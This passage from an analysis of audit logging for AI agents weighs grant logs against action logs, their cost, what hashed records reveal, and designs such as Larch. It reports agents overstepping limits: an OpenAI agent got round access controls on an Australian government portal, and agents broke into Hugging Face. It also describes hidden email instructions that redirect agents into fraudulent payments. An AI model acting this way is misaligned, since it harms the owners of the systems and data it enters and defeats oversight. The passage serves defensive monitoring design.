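This works only if the bank and the agent keep separate records. The draft is inconsistent about who records an action. One passage has the agent write the action records and gives services a separate "service record", which isn't among the four types. Other passages have the service log each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports. The second arrangement is much better for catching misuse, because an agent redirected by a hidden instruction might leave out the payments that matter. A thief who controls the agent's machine could also add matching entries to the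 agent's records.

Spotting the twenty unusual payments requires some detail in each record. The sample action record names the service and the operation, such as creating an event, but not the event's details. A similar payment record would show only that the agent used the bank to make a payment. Twenty of those would look like normal activity, so each record also needs the payee and the amount, or a hash of them that someone can later check against the original values.

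Refusals are worth recording too. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that logs refused requests as well as successful ones. If someone testing the limits of the firm's grant tried to pay €5,000, then €1,000, then €501, the bank would refuse all three, and those refusals might be the only warning before the first payment of €499.

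After a theft, action records show how much damage there is to repair. The grant entry shows that the firm's agent could read everything in the "Suppliers" folder. From that alone, the owner would have to assume that the thief had read it all and warn every supplier. The mail provider's records might show that he opened only eleven messages. Cloudflare used its remaining logs in the same way after the Drift theft.

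Monitoring actions can also catch an agent breaking into a system it was never granted access to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and contained the incident within an hour. Other cases took much longer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around the access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI connected them to the attack four days after Hugging Face made it public.

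A shared trace identifier would probably not have shortened those delays. It links records when every agent in the chain passes it along, and an agent breaking into a system may not.

### What they still miss

An action record shows that the agent paid €180 to a trade magazine, but it would look the same whether the agent had paid a real bill or mistaken an advertising offer for an invoice. The interaction record wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the owner had told the agent to pay invoices and it appeared to be doing so. To catch the mistake, somebody has to know that the firm never ordered an advertisement. Help Net Security likewise notes that a full investigation needs business outcomes from the application's own records.

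Infosecurity Magazine recommends also recording what an agent read before it acted, including documents and messages from other agents, and when it retrieved them. An investigator could then find the email whose hidden text redirected the agent, and could tell an attack from a mistake. But the record would also contain the firm's incoming mail, and it still couldn't show what the owner wanted. If an attacker deceived her into approving something, the interaction record would contain a genuine approval.

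Records can also be missing or false. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer two protections. With *attestation*, a record comes with evidence of which software produced it and how that software was configured. With a transparency log, the recorder can't later deny that the record existed. Neither helps if an employee of the mail provider copies the firm's mailbox without making a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz say their draft doesn't address services that refuse to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

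A payment is easier to check than the reading of a message. If the bank pays an invoice without logging it, the firm's balance still falls by €340 and the supplier has the money. A mail provider that lets someone read a message without logging it may leave no trace. An action log therefore adds the least certainty where the firm has only one company's records to rely on.

### 36,000 records

Logging every action would produce a record for each of the purchasing agent's 36,000 tool calls over 90 days, while logging its grant takes one entry. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record is about 410 bytes without spaces. Adding a 64-byte signature, a common size, brings it to about 480 bytes, so the firm's action records would total roughly 17 MB, the size of a few photographs.

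For a million such firms, assuming grant entries are the same size, the figures are:

| | Log of original grants | Log of every action |
|---|---|---|
| Entries a day | About 11,000 | 400 million |
| Average rate | One every 8 seconds | 4,630 a second |
| New data a day | About 5 MB | About 190 GB |

The action log would grow almost seven times as fast as the certificate logs that Li and colleagues measured in 2019, which together grew by 28 GB a day. Storing the records would take at least 43 servers like the one Andersen tested for WAVE, each handling 110 writes a second, and more at busy times of day. Large companies routinely run systems of this size. At WAVE's average of 10.7 milliseconds to store a record, the purchasing agent would spend only about four seconds a day waiting for its 400 records.

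Recording what the agent reads costs more. If each tool call brought in 10 kB of text, the firm would have to store another 360 MB, which is still cheap.

People's time is scarcer. If the owner spent five seconds reading each action record, she would need 50 hours over the 90 days, or 33 minutes a day. If she instead used a filter that flagged 1% of ordinary actions, it would raise 360 false alarms. Checking these at ten minutes each would take 60 hours, longer than reading everything.

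She would do much better to filter only the payments. The same 1% would give 18 false alarms among 1,800 genuine invoices, taking three hours in all. If the filter also flagged all twenty false payments, then

20 / (20 + 18) ≈ 53%

of the alarms would be real. The company with 10,000 grants a month had about a 1% chance that any alarm was real. The action filter does better here because one wrongful grant appears in the grant log once, while misuse often repeats itself. An attacker who stopped after a single payment would lower the share to one in 19.

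A simple rule might be enough for this case. Suppose the bank alerted the owner whenever the agent paid a new supplier three times in a month. If she stopped the agent before the fourth payment, the firm would lose €1,497 instead of €9,980. The bank could apply this rule with its private records and a quick message, without anyone publishing the payments.

### What hashed records reveal

Publishing the action log in readable form would let competitors and thieves see every payment. Publishing only hashes hides the contents, but Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that an entry still reveals when an interaction took place.

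Suppose a public log has an entry for each payment, with a pseudonym for the firm, the time to the second, and a hash that outsiders can't guess. If payments under one pseudonym drop from the usual 20 a day to three, a reader who counts the entries can tell that the firm may be in trouble, but not yet which firm it is.

The clay supplier can find out, because it knows when the firm paid its own invoices. With a million firms each making 20 payments a day, spread evenly, the chance that any given firm pays somebody in a particular second is 20 / 86,400, or about 0.00023. The number of other firms that match *k* known payments is on average

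1,000,000 × 0.00023ᵏ

After one payment, an average of about 230 other pseudonyms match. After two, the average number of other matches falls to about 0.05, so the supplier has almost certainly found the firm. If firms pay mostly in working hours, the supplier might need a third payment. Once it has found the firm, it can follow all the firm's payments, including how many there are and when they happen.

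When both parties to a sale publish log entries, others can see who is trading with whom. For example, a clay supplier can see that its customer is buying from a rival if the rival logs its side of the sale under the same trace identifier as the customer. Using a new pseudonym for every entry would prevent much of this, but the firm's monitor would then need a private list to find and check the firm's entries.

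According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the identifiers an agent carries can also reveal to a service how large a task is, who took part earlier and how the work was divided. They suggest replacing the chain of identifiers, at the boundary between two companies, with an opaque identifier that only the first company can interpret. This keeps the freight company from learning such details about the ceramics firm's task. But an investigator then needs the ceramics firm's help to trace the chain back, and the firm might refuse if it was at fault.

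Batching removes most of the timing information. The bank could put all its customers' records for the day into one Merkle tree and publish only the root. Outsiders would see one hash a day, whether the ceramics firm had made 20 payments or none. But until it publishes the root, the bank can change that day's records without leaving evidence. Publishing a root every hour would shorten this period to an hour and still hide each firm's payments among those of the bank's other customers.

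### Mixed designs

These costs come mostly from publishing action records and from reading them, and much less from keeping them. A principal could publish grants and keep action records private in at least three ways:

| Design | Who can open a record | When | What stops the holder from withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records with public hashes | Whoever stores it, such as the bank | In an audit or dispute | A second copy, or a rule that counts a missing record against the holder |
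| Records of consequential actions only | Whoever stores it | In an audit or dispute | The same, plus a list in the grant of the actions that need a record |
| Encrypted records of each credential use | The account holder | Whenever she has her decryption key | Nothing, if she is the one who wants to hide it |

The Traefik product is of the first kind. A gateway between an organisation's agents and the services they call checks each request against the organisation's policy. It records the decision, the policy behind it, and the person and agent involved. Fingerprints of the gateway's logs go into a transparency log, while the contents stay in storage the customer controls. Independently run witnesses can confirm that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history they have already seen. Traefik Labs planned to release the product by 30 September 2026. This description relies on the company's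 own claims. A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it.

With daily roots, the bank could prove the €340 payment by revealing one record and a short proof. For a tree of 20 million payments from that day, the proof would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, and would disclose nothing about other customers. The published root stops the bank from editing the record after a dispute begins.

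A hash doesn't stop the bank from claiming to have lost the record, because nobody can recover a payment from a hash. The bank could send the firm a signed copy of each record as it pays. It could also number the payments under each grant, so that an investigator who received numbers 212 and 214 would know to ask for 213. Losing an awkward record may still cost the bank less than producing it, so a contract could make the bank bear the loss when it can't produce a record, much as German law makes a business bear the loss from an unregistered withdrawal of authority.

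The second design reduces the number of records. Kühlewind and Birkholz already say that "consequential" records are the ones that should go to a transparency log before they leave the system that produced them, but they don't define the word. For the ceramics firm, recording only payments would leave 1,800 of the 36,000 actions. Recording only payments over €2,000 would leave 12 and miss all 20 of the €499 payments. So the kind of action is probably a better test than the amount paid.

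Leaving minor actions out of a log can make a theft harder to catch early. In the Drift theft, a log of exports alone would have left out the thieves' five days of preparation at Cloudflare, when someone might have noticed them.

Whoever keeps the records also shouldn't decide afterwards which actions were consequential. The grant could specify these in advance in one more field, such as "record all payments and any export of more than 100 messages". If the firm's bank statement then showed a payment with no matching record, the bank would clearly have broken the terms. The public would see this recording requirement but not the records themselves.

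The third design is close to Larch, a research system for logging in to websites that Dauterman and colleagues published in 2023. It makes creating the record a condition of using the credential:

1. The user's device and a log server each hold part of the secret for an account, so neither can log in alone.
2. When the user wants to log in, her device encrypts the name of the website and sends it to the log server. It also shows cryptographically, without revealing the name, that the record is correct.
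3. The log server stores the encrypted record, then contributes its part of the login.
4. The user can later download her records and decrypt them.

Someone who takes over the device can't log in without leaving a record, and the site the user is visiting is hidden from the log server. A login takes roughly 75 to 150 milliseconds, depending on the method. If the purchasing agent logged in this way for each of its 400 daily calls, the logins would take at most about a minute a day. The larger drawback is that nobody can log in while the log server is down.

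Larch records logins but not what happens after them. A thief who stole an access token after the agent had logged in could use it without leaving a record, so a version for agents would need the log server to take part in every payment order. Even then, the firm would learn only that its credential had been used at the bank at 09:14, and would have to ask the bank for the amount. Whoever runs the log server would still see when and how often the agent worked. They could also delete old records, so the firm would want to keep its own copies or use more than one server.

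This design works well when the principal is the victim, because the owner could check every use of her agent's credential without letting a log operator or a competitor do the same. If the firm had invented the supplier to hide profits from the tax office, however, it would hold the only key to those records, and the bank would be a better source for the inspector.
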